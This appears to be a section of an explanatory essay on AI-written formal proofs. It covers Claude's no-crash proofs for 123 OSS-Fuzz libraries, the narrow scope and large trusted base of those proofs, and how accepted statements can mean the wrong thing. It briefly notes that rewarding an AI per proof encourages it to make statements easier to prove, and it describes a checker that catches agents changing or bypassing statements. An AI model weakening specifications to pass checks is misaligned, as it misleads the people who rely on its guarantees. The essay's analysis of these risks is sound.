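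A proof about the physical world does not protect against an attacker who finds cases where its model of that world is wrong, and stronger attackers are better at finding such cases. Omohundro's argument shows why people would want a proof that a laboratory cannot release a pathogen, but it does not provide the biological knowledge that such a proof would need.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

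Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easier, and for software it already has. Experts took years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, all written by Claude, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

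The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that such programs never crash, violate memory safety or fail an internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points and hold only "for inputs under 64 MB within a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment".

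That sentence limits the guarantee in three ways. An application has no guarantee if it calls a function that none of the test programs use. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet the requirement, because it would never crash. The proofs also cover only the versions of these libraries for RISC-V, a family of processors that few personal computers use, and not the versions that most people run.

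The proofs are about compiled code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most personal computers, although x86 instructions are harder to model. Instead of the compiler, users have to trust formal models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that this trusted base is still huge and that both models need testing of their own.

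Nobody can read these proofs in full. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while Keles puts it at a billion lines. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading even 180 million lines would take about 17 years. Users therefore depend entirely on the statements and on the checker. The checker was Rocq, in which an earlier Claude model had helped find seven proofs of False that March.

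### When statements cost more than proofs

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification common, because it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense as long as the proof checker rejects it. This holds for the proof, but the checker will still accept a valid proof of a useless statement.

When a proof took years, experts had good reason to choose the statement carefully. Keles points out that their reputations depended on it, and that other researchers reviewed and built on the results. AI now produces proofs much faster than people can review their statements. Rewarding an AI system for each finished proof also encourages it to make the statement easier to prove.

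Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe a case in which researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it. Lean would therefore correctly accept a proof of the translated statement, even though the original step is false.

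Such errors are common. In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. Models of existing programs can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the description from a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

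These errors arise in honest work, whereas the worst kernel bugs of 2026 needed carefully constructed input. Someone who does not expect an attack will therefore probably gain more from an hour spent reading the statement than from a second proof checker. In a barrier problem, the equivalent error is an accidentally empty set, like the earlier unsafe set with the mistyped sign. An engineer can catch it by finding one state in the starting set and confirming that the unsafe set contains a known crash.

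Someone also has to check that the AI proved the statement it received. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes language-model agents that write Rocq proofs about whether computer tasks meet their deadlines. When an agent reports that it has finished, a separate program confirms that Rocq accepts the file and that the agent has neither changed the statement nor bypassed it. This program is conservative and may reject valid proofs. But it adds to the trusted base, because nobody has verified the program yet and it assumes that two large libraries are safe to import.

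Checking that a formal model matches a real program is harder. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically, with a verified translator if possible. An easier option is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors but does not prove that the two match.
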